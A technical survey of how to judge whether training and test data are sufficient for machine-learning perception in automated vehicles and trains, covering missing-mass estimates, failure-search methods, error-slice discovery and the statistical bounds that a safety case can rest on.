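J(n) = (h⁴ / 4) · ∫ (∇²f̂(x))² dx + 1 / ((2√π)ᵈ · n · hᵈ).

The first term reflects the detail lost by smoothing and grows with the bandwidth. Its ∇² measures how sharply the density curves. The second term reflects random variation between samples and shrinks as the team records more events or increases the bandwidth.

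The researchers first tested the measure on artificial data with two parameters and a known distribution, where they could calculate the true error by repeating the estimate 200 times. The measure followed the true error as the sample grew but was consistently somewhat higher, so a team relying on it would tend to collect too much data.

They then applied it to about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of recorded driving by 20 people. They described each event by its average deceleration, loss of speed and final speed. They left out events that ended in a full stop because the many final speeds of zero would have made the approximation less accurate. They fitted a curve to J twice, once allowing all three numbers to depend on one another and once assuming that deceleration is independent of the other two.

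| Assumption | Fitted curve | Events needed for J = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| All three numbers may be related | 0.019 · n^(−0.18) | About 28,000 |
| Deceleration is independent of the speeds | 0.017 · n^(−0.26) | About 800 |

The same 2,800 events are therefore either more than three times the required amount or a tenth of it. De Gelder and colleagues justify the independence assumption by the fairly low correlation between deceleration and the other numbers. But quantities with a low correlation can still be related at the extremes, for instance if the hardest braking happens mostly at high speed.

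From experience with this dataset, the researchers suggest a threshold of 0.01 for studying ordinary driving and about 0.001 for studying edge cases as well. Extending their curves to 0.001 gives about 50,000 events with the independence assumption and over 10 million without it. Extrapolation this far beyond 2,800 events is very uncertain, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the assumption matters.

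Squaring the error also makes the measure insensitive to rare events. Suppose 1% of all braking is emergency braking and the data contain none of it. If each event is described by one number, and the two kinds of braking follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 that barely overlap, the omission adds only about 0.00006 to the true integrated squared error, a small fraction of even the strict threshold. The omission would not show up in J at all, because the team calculates J from the recorded events.

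In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) instead concentrate on the part of the distribution that leads to crashes. They used 63 hours of recorded driving to generate simulated tests of a simple cruise control. To see how much the limited data mattered, they resampled the recorded scenarios 1,000 times and recalculated the crash probability each time. The estimated risk when approaching a slower vehicle was 0.043 crashes per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.024.

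A single event shortly before the 37th hour caused a small peak in the estimated risk. The recording car, driving at 27.9 metres per second, approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5 metres per second. Resampling the earlier data could not have produced this event, because resampling only reuses scenarios the car has already recorded. The calculated uncertainty therefore leaves out much of what a longer recording might reveal.

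### Error estimates for a train's obstacle detector

Engineers can also estimate a trained network's failure rate without first listing the types of input it might receive. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) does this for driverless freight trains that use cameras to detect obstacles on the track. The estimate covers errors on test images. The dangerous error is reporting a clear track when something is on it.

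In the simpler of their two methods, the team shows the network n images of obstacles and counts the misses. If p̂ is the share missed, the true miss rate p has the approximate upper limit

p ≤ p̂ + 1/(2n) + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z depends on the required confidence and is 3.09 for 99.9%. For a miss rate of about 4%, keeping the margin above p̂ to 0.001 takes 367,702 images. Peleska and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, for instance if it recognises a hat only because there is a face beneath it.

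A miss rate of 4% would be far too high for a detector working alone. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* explains how a train might still be safe with three modules of two detection channels each, in which one channel uses a neural network and the other can use conventional image processing. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. If the channels fail independently, both channels of a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, and all three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³. The paper assumes two obstacles or degraded images every 24 hours, which gives a hazard rate of

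(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

well below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷.

Unseen types can invalidate this calculation. Suppose one obstacle in 2,500 belongs to a type that was missing from everyone's development data and that all six channels fail to detect. The hazard rate from this type alone would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the tolerable rate. To keep the rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, such types must account for less than about one obstacle in 830,000. The paper proposes a statistical test for independence that compares which pixels the two channels relied on, but the test can use only the obstacles in its images.

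Peleska and colleagues consider the independence of the images the crucial problem with the simpler method. Obstacles that look different to people may not be independent samples for a network, and a test that ignores the network's structure cannot show that the images exercised all its relevant parts. This objection would not apply if every image were drawn at random from real operation, because the limit would then hold whatever happened inside the network. But a train that met one obstacle every 12 hours would take about 500 years to meet 367,702, so in practice a team has to stage or select most of its images.

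They therefore prefer to calculate equivalence classes from the trained network and require test images in each class. If testing reveals a new class, the team extends the test set. The earlier freight-train paper had proposed deciding when enough images had been tested by applying Hauer and colleagues' criterion with one hypothetical class of obstacles that the network misses. Peleska and colleagues found it easier to use simulation to estimate how likely an image is to fall into an undiscovered class. Both methods still need a database that includes the unusual obstacles a train will meet.

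### Independent samples from the right places

Repeated records of one event can make all these estimates too optimistic. In the example with 1,000 rare types, suppose the software cuts every encounter in two and counts the halves as separate scenarios. Every type in the data now occurs at least twice, so F₁ is zero and the estimated missing mass falls from 0.61% to zero, although the team has collected no new data. It is safer to treat each drive as one unit and count the types that occur in only one drive.

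Even separate drives can be too similar. The 63 hours in de Gelder and Op den Camp's study came from 20 drivers who each drove the same 50-kilometre route six times, so the data would include an unusual junction on that route about 120 times but never one a street away. De Gelder and Op den Camp also tested whether the number of scenarios in one hour was related to the number in the next. They found no significant relationship for two categories but a possible one for approaching slower vehicles (P = 0.023), which would make their uncertainty estimate for that category less reliable.

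Errors in assigning scenarios to types can raise or lower the estimate. If labelling mistakes create 50 false types with one example each in 50,000 scenarios, the estimated missing mass rises by 0.1 percentage points. Putting everything unfamiliar into the nearest existing type, as a codebook does, is more dangerous because it lowers the estimate. Even with correct assignment, dividing the same recordings into finer or coarser types changes how many types occur only once.

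All the methods depend on future traffic having the same distribution as the recorded traffic. Before electric scooters reached the streets, their probability was zero, and no analysis of types seen only once could have predicted them. A recent change can also go unnoticed when old recordings outnumber new ones. A team can check for this by estimating the missing mass from its older data and comparing the predicted number of new types with the number found in its latest drives.

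More recording does not help if the car is in the wrong place. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting further data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. De Gelder and Op den Camp similarly note that data from different operating conditions may misrepresent the actual operational design domain. A team can make this problem visible by estimating the missing mass separately for each region:

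M = Σ wᵣ · Mᵣ,

where wᵣ is the share of future driving in region r and Mᵣ is the missing mass there. If 95% of the driving will be in flat country, with a missing mass of 0.01%, and 5% in mountains where the team has recorded nothing, the total could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 5%. Ten times as much data from the flat country would barely lower the upper figure, while a few hundred hours in the mountains could lower it considerably.

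## Searching for unknown critical combinations

An estimate of missing mass indicates how much of traffic a team has not yet seen, but not which scenarios to collect. To find those scenarios, the team has to search for failures, and the right method depends on what is unknown.

The team may not know that a condition matters. If nobody has a label for people carrying large sheets of cardboard, no list of combinations will include them. The team may also know about two conditions, such as dark clothing and a wet road, but never have considered them together. Or it may have plenty of images of a combination but not know that the detector fails on it.

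| Search method | Condition nobody has named | New combination of named conditions | Familiar combination, unknown danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying people to find errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching labelled data for high error | No | If the data contain it | Yes |
| Clustering failures | If the data contain it and someone recognises it | If the data contain it | Yes |
| Searching in simulation | No | If the simulator can produce it | If the simulator can produce it |
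| Saving uncertain or unfamiliar inputs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Mainly if the network is uncertain |
| Reports from vehicles in service | If the failure leaves a trace | If the failure leaves a trace | If the failure leaves a trace |

A missed pedestrian is not always a critical failure. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2021) reviews 86 papers and separates triggering conditions, such as glare, from traffic situations in which a hazard is very likely to cause harm. If glare hides a vehicle ahead for one frame, the software that tracks objects over time will probably keep track of it. Most of the methods below find triggering conditions, so engineers still have to work out whether the car could hit someone.

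### Paying people to find confident errors

Burton and colleagues state that designers will not know some critical combinations, and their only source for this is the 2014 journal version of *Beat the Machine*, a study of software that classifies web pages. The study supports the general point that models make confident errors their builders do not expect, but it does not show that such errors come from combinations of conditions, or how common they are in driving.

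In the 2011 workshop version of *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tested two classifiers that help advertisers avoid pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a person checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hate-speech page that it passed as harmless. Checking the pages with the least confident classifications is faster, but it misses errors made with high confidence.

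The researchers therefore paid people on a crowdsourcing site to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers received one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted reviewers confirmed. The first version worked poorly because workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than harmful pages it had missed. The researchers then set separate tasks for the two kinds of error and made the reward proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

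For comparison, other people checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. For hate speech, they found errors in 9% of pages, while the paid workers found errors in 27% of their submissions. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless.

The errors found with Beat the Machine also formed patterns. A new model could learn to classify those pages, which would be difficult if the errors were unrelated. A model trained on them did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and the reverse was also true, so the two methods revealed different weaknesses. Attenberg and colleagues did not retrain the original classifiers, and they warn that adding many extreme errors to a training set can make some models worse.

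Researchers have since adapted the idea. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded participants for finding images that classifiers got wrong. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, software approximates a model's confident predictions with simple rules, and workers then try to contradict them. For the pedestrian detector, a rule might be "an upright shape with two visible legs is a person", and a worker might submit a photograph of someone behind a sheet of cardboard. People can introduce conditions missing from both the labels and the data, but only if they think of them and can photograph them safely.

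### Finding subgroups with high error

Software can also search existing test results for subgroups, or slices, in which a network does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice S by the condition

average loss in S > average loss overall + ε,

where ε is a chosen margin. The members must also have something recognisable in common, since otherwise the set of all failures would qualify. The search needs validation data, because a network often fits its training images so well that few errors remain there. The results can then guide the collection of training data.

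One approach is to cluster failures by the network's internal representation of them and then look for a description of each cluster in words. This can reveal a condition nobody has labelled, but according to *HiBug2* (2025), such methods often have difficulty producing coherent groups. For example, in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025), the top group from one clustering method contained 64% of all the people the network missed in the test, which is too broad for a team to know what data to collect.

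Gannamaneni and colleagues instead start with a list of conditions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels every image, and a search program examines each condition and each pair of conditions. They tested whether a network could recognise a person in 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The network was wrong on 5.6% of all images but on 69% of those showing a woman in a hat, often because it reported an object instead of a person.

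With CLIP's labels, the error for women in hats appeared to be only 38%, because the labelled group included many other images. If a share p of the images in a group have the right label, e is the true error rate for the condition and e₀ the rate for the wrongly included images, then

observed error = p · e + (1 − p) · e₀.

In the earlier night example, the detector missed 75.5% of people in dark clothing on wet roads and 0.5% of the others. If only half the labels for the group were right, the observed miss rate would be 38%. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per label by hand to estimate the share of correct labels. A simplified correction, which assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the network's errors, raised the estimate for women in hats to 61%. That assumption is doubtful for dark, wet scenes, which are difficult both to label and for the network to process.

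Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, let a language model propose the conditions. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model suggests reasons why a detector might fail, and a vision-language model describes sampled image regions to suggest more.
2. The software turns each reason into a testable statement, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".
3. The vision-language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the statement fits each object.
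4. The software keeps the statement if the detector's errors become more frequent as the score rises.

Researchers at Apple tested the method on about 12,000 images and the errors of four object detectors. Three experts defined 21 groups of failures, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the members of these groups and of 21 similar groups for another task. On average, 73% of the tested method's ten highest-ranked objects for each expert group belonged to that group, compared with 63% for the method from *HiBug2*. The tested method's 102 statements matched 90% of the expert groups, but the language model that judged the matches had also helped write the statements.

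The 90% applies only to failures that the experts had already named. Before the test, the researchers replaced the detectors' outputs outside the expert groups with correct ones, so the benchmark contained no other failures to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the statements may be incomplete and that the analysis can miss errors that are under-represented in the data.

A search can also concentrate on conditions that engineers already consider risky. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) gives each of six conditions a weight, including 0.23 for people near vehicles and 0.15 for small or distant people. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of the conditions present in it. Hüger tested a small pedestrian detector on the 200 highest-scoring frames out of 1,000 street frames. The detector missed someone in a risky condition in 98.5% of these frames, compared with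 34.0% of 200 random frames.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears. A miss counted only in frames with a score above zero, and 634 of the 1,000 frames scored zero. A random selection could therefore reach only about 37%, even if every other frame contained a miss. The detector was also very weak, missing 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random frames. For several conditions, the scores were based on the detector's boxes, so a frame in which it detected nobody could not count as showing a distant person. The pool contained only two night frames, so no selection method could have found more. Hüger recommends reporting such gaps with the results.

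### Searching in simulation and altering images

In a simulator, engineers can create the combinations that their recordings lack. For the child behind the parked van, they might vary the car's speed, the child's distance and walking speed, the height of the sun and the colour of the child's coat. With 20 values for each of these five parameters, a full grid would take 3.2 million runs. A guided search instead starts with perhaps 100 random runs and keeps the ten in which the car came closest to the child. It then changes their parameters slightly, runs the new versions, and repeats the process.

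To compare runs, the software needs a measure of danger. If the child appears at distance d, the car travels at speed v, the detector needs time t to find the child, and the car brakes at rate a, the remaining margin is

margin = d − v · t − v² / (2a).

If a child is 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² stops 2.9 metres short of the child when its detector takes 0.3 seconds. If the detector takes 0.8 seconds, the margin is −2.7 metres and the car hits the child. A simulation that assumes a fixed detection time can reveal dangerous traffic situations, but not the conditions that slow detection. If the simulator also renders the images and runs the detector, the search can discover that a dark coat on a wet road lengthens the detection time. The search still cannot find a condition that nobody has built into the simulator, and a failure on rendered images may come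 from the rendering.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used a simpler technique, altering real test images. They first measured data quality, using a measure such as k-projection coverage. If the data fell short of a target, they added images and checked whether the network did worse on them. They then repeated the process with other measures. They tested a stop-sign recogniser and a network that marks the railway track in images taken from trains.

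| Network | Test images | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Synthetic snow added | Signs missed | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs | Generated to produce missing neuron patterns | Signs missed | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Railway track | Synthetic fog added | Mean overlap with correct areas | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway track | Random pixel noise added | Mean overlap with correct areas | 57.89% | Under 5% |

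In another stop-sign test, software calculated small pixel changes meant to make the network classify other images as stop signs. The changes worked in 25.82% of cases.

The railway data already covered 712 of 714 pairs of labelled conditions (99.7%), but the weather labels did not include fog. The researchers found this weakness only after they noticed the missing label, because the coverage figure counted only pairs of labelled conditions.

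Sahu and Carlan treat a fall in performance as a sign that new test images are useful, but performance also falls on images that could never occur. A network that misses 98% of artificial signs may have a serious weakness, or the signs may no longer look like signs. Both agree that someone must check whether artificial failures could occur in the operational design domain. Neither study retrained its network, so neither shows that adding snow or fog to the training set would have helped.

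### Deciding what a car should save

A car in service can save images for later training when its network is uncertain about them, but this method misses images that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

Novelty detection instead compares an input with the training data. The network describes each image internally as a list of numbers z, and the car saves an image x if

min ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖ > T,

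that is, if even the nearest training image xᵢ is further away than a threshold T. This can work when the network is confident, but it fails if the network's description leaves out what is new. A person behind cardboard may look to the network like an ordinary wall.

Sahu and Carlan tested a related monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity. The network missed 7.9% of stop signs in the snowy images that the monitor accepted, down from 32.6%. The monitor barely helped against the calculated pixel changes, where the rate of false stop signs fell from about 26% to 22%. These rates cover only the accepted images, so a monitor that rejected nearly everything could also have a low rate.

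False alarms limit how sensitive such a trigger can be. A car that records 10 frames a second produces about 5 million frames in 139 hours, the average time between encounters with wheelchair users in the earlier example. If the trigger wrongly saves 0.1% of ordinary frames, the team receives about 5,000 ordinary frames and at most 50 that show the wheelchair user.

*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) lists near misses, along with anomalies and departures from the operational design domain, as events to detect. A near miss can reveal a problem even when the input looked ordinary. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that some safety considerations become apparent only once a system operates in the real world.

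But many failures in service go unreported. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, which customers eventually report, with hate speech that a filter has passed, which the company may never hear about. A collision, like fraud, gets noticed, but nobody reports that a detector missed a person on the far pavement. The team can find some of these cases afterwards. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 20 metres, software can check the earlier frames in which the same person was 40 metres away. It can also use lidar data to find people the camera missed entirely.

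### One cycle for the pedestrian detector

Suppose, using invented figures, that the team starts with the 10,000 night images from the earlier example, in which the detector missed 200 people. Clustering software puts 160 of the misses in one group. An engineer looks through them and notices dark coats and shining asphalt. This could be a coincidence, since many people wear dark coats at night, so annotators label clothing and road surface in all 10,000 images, including those in which the detector succeeded.

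| Clothing | Missed on a dry road | Missed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 17 of 5,800 (0.3%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Dark | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) |

Dark clothing and a wet road each multiply the miss rate by about 2.7. If these effects multiplied together, the detector would miss about 2% of people when both conditions were present. It misses 75.5%, so the high miss rate is specific to the combination. The cause might still be something that occurs with the wet road, such as reflections from street lamps. To test this, the team films the same actor at one crossing and changes the coat, wets the road and switches off the lamps, one step at a time.

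The team then adds clothing and road surface to its categorisations, much as it would split a class after a counterexample, and relabels the training set. Only about 100 of the 5,000 night encounters are relevant, so the team decides to collect 400 more relevant encounters for training and 500 for testing, from separate drives. At this share of 2%, it would need to record 45,000 random night encounters. On rainy evenings, when the share is 10%, it would need 9,000, and staged recordings could reduce the number further.

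When retraining, the team can also give more weight to images from the subgroup it has found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for bicycles partly hidden by people, using images already in the training set. Ordinary further training on all bicycle images raised the detector's bicycle score, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 27.20 to 28.58. Giving more weight to images of partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.59. This is direct evidence that identifying a subgroup can improve training, but the score covers all bicycles and does not measure performance on other objects.

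Suppose the retrained pedestrian detector misses 30 of the 500 new test encounters, or 6%. That is a large improvement, but a target of less than 1% with 95% confidence allows only one miss in 500. The team must do another round or restrict the car on wet nights until the detector improves. It cannot use the original 10,000 images to confirm the repair, because it used them to choose what to repair.

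The team must also check the older classes by running both versions of the detector on the same test images. Suppose that, among 400 encounters with partly hidden children, the new version misses nine children whom the old one found and finds one whom the old one missed. If both versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur about 1% of the time. But if the versions disagree on ten encounters in each of 50 classes, there is about a 42% chance that at least one class will look this bad by luck. The team should therefore retest the class of partly hidden children on new images and hold back the release in the meantime.

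### Why finding failures does not prove safety

In a proposition attached to the doctoral thesis *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, de Gelder (2022) calls searching for failures a common and intuitive way to assess an automated driving system (ADS), but "not effective for proving that the ADS is safe". The number of failures a search finds depends on where and how hard people look. The 27% in *Beat the Machine* and the 98.5% in Hüger's test come from selected cases, and neither is a failure rate in normal use.

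A search that finds nothing is also ambiguous, because the system may be safe or the search may be poor. Even a successful search supports only a lower limit on risk:

risk ≥ Σ pᵢ · mᵢ · sᵢ,

where the sum covers the separate failures found so far, pᵢ is how often each combination occurs, mᵢ is how often the detector then misses someone, and sᵢ is the average harm from a miss. A safety case needs an upper limit, and the sum leaves out every failure that nobody has found. The two methods in *Beat the Machine* found largely different errors, so a team cannot assume that one exhausted search has left little for another to find.

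Search finds more failures for engineers to repair. Estimates of the failures that remain have to come from random samples of traffic. In the example, reducing the miss rate for dark clothing on wet roads from 75.5% to 6% would lower the overall night miss rate from 2.0% to about 0.6%, if the other rates stayed the same. The search made that improvement possible, but the team would need a fresh random sample of night encounters to show that the rate had fallen to 0.6%.

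## What the combined criteria can show in a safety argument

Suppose the team behind the pedestrian detector has met all three of the 2017 criteria. Its training set is large and varied and includes every critical scenario the engineers know about, and they have searched systematically for combinations they had overlooked. The team now wants to use this work in a safety case to support the top claim that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies is acceptable. The argument from the data to that claim needs four premises, and the criteria support some of them much better than others.

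### The argument as premises

| Premise | Main support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Class list: the defined classes describe almost all of operation | Systematic identification of equivalence classes | A condition nobody has labelled, such as a wet road |
| Sufficient data: each critical class has enough training examples | Data volume and coverage of known critical scenarios | 500 frames that all show one person, or labels that leave people out |
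| Even performance: the network performs well throughout each class | Independent tests of the trained network | A hidden subgroup in which the detector misses most people |
| Small remainder: little probability lies outside the classes | Statistical coverage, expressed as an upper limit on the missing mass | A change in traffic, or software that puts every unfamiliar scenario into the nearest class |

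The class list and the small remainder are separate premises that need different evidence. Engineers support the class list by analysing the domain as they have described it, and the small remainder by sampling real traffic, which can contain things the description leaves out.

The data criteria give the least support to the claim that a network performs evenly within an equivalence class. Well-chosen classes make the claim plausible, but a network can process inputs differently even when an engineer considers them equivalent. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with complete autopilots. Coverage criteria for driving tests normally assume determinacy, which means that an autopilot able to complete a manoeuvre from one state could also complete it from every intermediate state. Many test methods also assume rationality, which means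 that an autopilot that passes a hard test would pass easier ones. Most of the eight open autopilots tested did not satisfy these properties. A car might therefore stop for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and hit one 25 metres ahead. The study concerns test scenarios and not training data, but its results undermine any inference from one success in a class to success throughout the class. Estimating performance from a large random sample of the class requires neither assumption.

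Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, separates doubts about the context of a safety argument from doubts about its inferences and its evidence. Doubts about evidence are partly statistical, so a confidence level can express them. The context includes what counts as a pedestrian and where pedestrians may appear. Burton thinks engineers can define this only qualitatively and may be ignorant of characteristics that matter. The class list is part of this context, so a 95% confidence level on a test result does not account for the chance that the list is poorly chosen.

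### Why coverage cannot replace testing

Suppose two teams train detectors on the same images, which cover every class and every pair of conditions. One team shrinks the images to reduce computation, so a pedestrian 60 metres away is only a few pixels tall. At that distance, the detector that uses full-size images misses 1% of people, and the one that uses shrunken images misses 30%. Because the training data has the same coverage in both cases, any conclusion based on coverage alone must apply to both detectors. A conclusion that the miss rate is below 5% would therefore be wrong for the detector that uses shrunken images.

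*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case in six stages while a team develops a machine-learning component. The corresponding claim in the data stage is only that the data requirements make it *possible* to develop a model that meets the safety requirements. A later stage tests whether a particular model meets them, using verification data that the developers have not seen.

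Good training coverage is still some evidence about performance. A detector trained on 500 encounters with wheelchair users will probably find them more often than one trained on none. A team can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with test results. Suppose the miss rate for a class must be either 0.1% or 5%, and the detector then passes 60 tests without a miss. If the team initially thought both rates equally likely, the probability of the 5% rate falls to about 4.7%. If good training coverage had led the team to start with a 10% probability for the 5% rate, that probability falls to about 0.5%.

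Nobody can justify the 10%, because it would have to be based on how well coverage has predicted performance in the past, and there is little evidence of that. The satellite-image experiment compared only two directions of transfer, and in Byun and colleagues' retraining tests no coverage criterion was consistently best. For now, coverage is a reason to expect good test results, but the number has to come from the tests themselves.

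### Separate confidence in data and results

Two of the three authors of the 2017 proposal addressed this step two years later. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, start from a contract between the network and the rest of the car. If an input i meets the assumptions A, the output of the network M must meet the guarantees G:

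A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

The assumptions might include how much of a pedestrian is hidden, and the guarantees how far the predicted box may be from the person. No network will keep such a contract for every input, so the safety case claims only a probability:

P(G | A) > required performance.

The team cannot measure this probability over the whole domain. It measures something on a sample S, such as the share of tests passed, and compares the result E(S) with a target. The safety case then relies on the inference

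E(S) > target ⇒ P(G | A) > required performance.

The paper offers these formulas as a basis for discussion and not as a complete mathematical model. Their use is to show where an argument needs support. Burton and colleagues mark six such points, three of which concern data and results:

| Point in the argument | What the team must justify |
|---|---|
| Training data | The data are sufficient to produce a model that meets its performance requirements |
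| Test data | The sample can reveal relevant faults and represents the input domain |
| Performance evidence | The measured result corresponds to performance in operation and extends to the whole domain, even where causes of failure are unknown |

The 2017 criteria apply mainly to the first row. The two demands on test data conflict, because a representative sample contains few rare combinations, and adding more changes its proportions. A team therefore needs either two test sets or a record of the true frequencies.

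Burton and colleagues use partly hidden pedestrians, for instance behind street furniture or a pushchair, to illustrate the problem. They looked inside the network instead of taking the obvious approach of counting how many hidden pedestrians in a test set the detector finds. They trained SqueezeNet, a small image network, on CityPersons, a set of street photographs with labelled pedestrians. They then searched for feature maps, which are grids of the network's activations, that responded to the lower half of the body.

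To check these feature maps, they used 383 test images from Munich and masked the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected. A map counted as active if its average value over the lower part of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole image. The ten maps the paper lists were active between 80.3% and 85.3% of the time with the legs visible, and between 5% and 25% with the legs masked.

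The result shows that parts of the network depend on seeing legs. It does not show that the network misses people whose legs are hidden, because the paper reports no miss rates for the masked images. In the one example image, the network still detects a woman whose lower half is masked, but it also mistakes a road sign for a person. Parts of the network that detect legs would also be expected to respond less when legs are masked. The experiment is useful mainly because an overall test score would not have revealed this dependence. A team that knows about it can check whether its test and training sets each include enough people with hidden legs. Burton and colleagues suggest retraining as one response but did not try it.

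They conclude that a test set can measure overall performance but may miss a systematic weakness, and that it is likely to share the training set's biases. They judge that existing evaluation methods provide evidence of only limited value for a safety case, and recommend combining several kinds of evidence whose limits engineers understand.

### An illustrative risk bound

A calculation with invented figures shows what the combined argument can deliver when everything goes well. Suppose ordinary driving makes up 98.9% of the scenarios a car meets and encounters with pedestrians at night make up 1%. The other 0.1% belongs to types absent from the team's data. If class k has share p_k and an upper failure bound u_k, M is the missing mass, and f is the failure rate on unseen types, then

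failure rate ≤ Σ p_k · u_k + M · f.

After n independent tests without a failure, u_k is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The team has no tests of the unseen types, so it assumes the worst case, f = 1.

| Part of operation | Share | Tests without a failure | Upper failure bound | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 98.9% | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Pedestrians at night | 1% | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
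| Unseen types | 0.1% | None | 1 | 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.001006 |

Night encounters are about 100 times rarer than ordinary driving but contribute as much to the total, because the team ran only a hundredth as many tests on them. The unseen types account for more than 99% of the total. If the team ran ten times as many tests on ordinary driving, again without a failure, the total would fall only from 0.001006 to about 0.001003. Proving that the car never fails in ordinary driving would give about the same total.

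At 120 scenarios an hour, a rate of 0.001006 would mean a failure about every eight hours. The real car might do far better, but the team could not show it with this argument. To get the total down to 0.00001, the team would have to reduce the contribution of the unseen types to about 0.000004. With f still at 1, the missing mass would have to be below 0.0004%. To show that with a finished class list, the team would need about 750,000 independent scenarios, all of which fit the list.

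The training set does not appear in the formula. Better training data can lower the true failure rates, which makes the network more likely to pass 10,000 tests in a row. Better data can also improve performance on unseen types through generalisation. But the team can lower the bound it claims only after measuring the improvement.

The worst case also assumes that none of the tests included an unseen type. This is realistic if the team tests class by class, on a track or in simulation, or discards recordings that fit no class. If the million tests were random draws from everything the car will meet, about 1,000 of them would involve unseen types, and a car that always failed on those could not pass every test. A million random tests without a failure would bound the overall failure rate at 0.000003, even without a class list.

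Test results are the better evidence where a team can get them, but each test needs a correct answer for comparison, and the count of tests starts again after the software changes. Classes let the team concentrate its tests on situations where a failure would be likely or severe.

The bound depends on several further assumptions.

The upper bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 night tests are consecutive frames in runs of 50, they may amount to only 200 separate encounters. The bound then rises from 0.0003 to 0.015, and the contribution of night pedestrians rises fiftyfold to 0.00015. The tests must also be a fair sample of each class. If they leave out pedestrians in dark clothing on wet roads, the bound does not apply to those encounters.

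The formula treats all failures as equally severe. If missing a pedestrian at night does 100 times as much harm as a typical failure in ordinary driving, the team should multiply the night contribution by 100. Each term then becomes p_k · u_k · s_k, where s_k is the average harm per failure. Nobody knows s_k for unseen types.

The total uses upper limits for ordinary driving, night pedestrians and the missing mass. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, so the guaranteed confidence in the total is 85%. To guarantee 95%, the team would have to replace 3/n with about 4.1/n. With 50 classes and the missing mass, the figure would be about 6.9/n. This correction is cautious, since the total can still be right when one of its parts is wrong.

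The share of each scenario type must be known, because if pedestrians at night make up 2% of winter scenarios instead of 1%, their contribution doubles. The 0.1% for unseen types must be an upper limit, because a Good-Turing estimate of 0.1% could easily be too low.

### What standards and law require of data

AMLAS, ISO 21448, the European aviation regulator's guidance and Article 10 of the EU AI Act all require engineers or companies to judge for themselves how much coverage is enough.

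| Document | What it requires | Data concerned | Numerical threshold for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS (2025) | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Development, internal test and verification data | None |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space | Verification and validation | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Attention to data quality and completeness | Data for AI in road vehicles | None in its abstract |
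| EASA guidance (2024) | Coverage of the whole operational design domain | Test data | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Training, validation and test data | None |

AMLAS, from the University of York, has the most detailed treatment of training data among these. Relevance means that the data match the place and hardware in which the network will work. Accuracy covers measurement and labelling. Balance concerns the proportions within a dataset, while completeness compares the dataset with the operational domain. The worked example by Paterson and colleagues sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 for detecting stop signs. This metric measures the model's performance, and a development team has to justify the minimum value from the safety requirements of its own system.

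ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to set and defend their own target for each hazard. Burton expected ISO/PAS 8800 and better assurance methods to extend the range of tasks for which engineers can argue that machine learning is safe enough.

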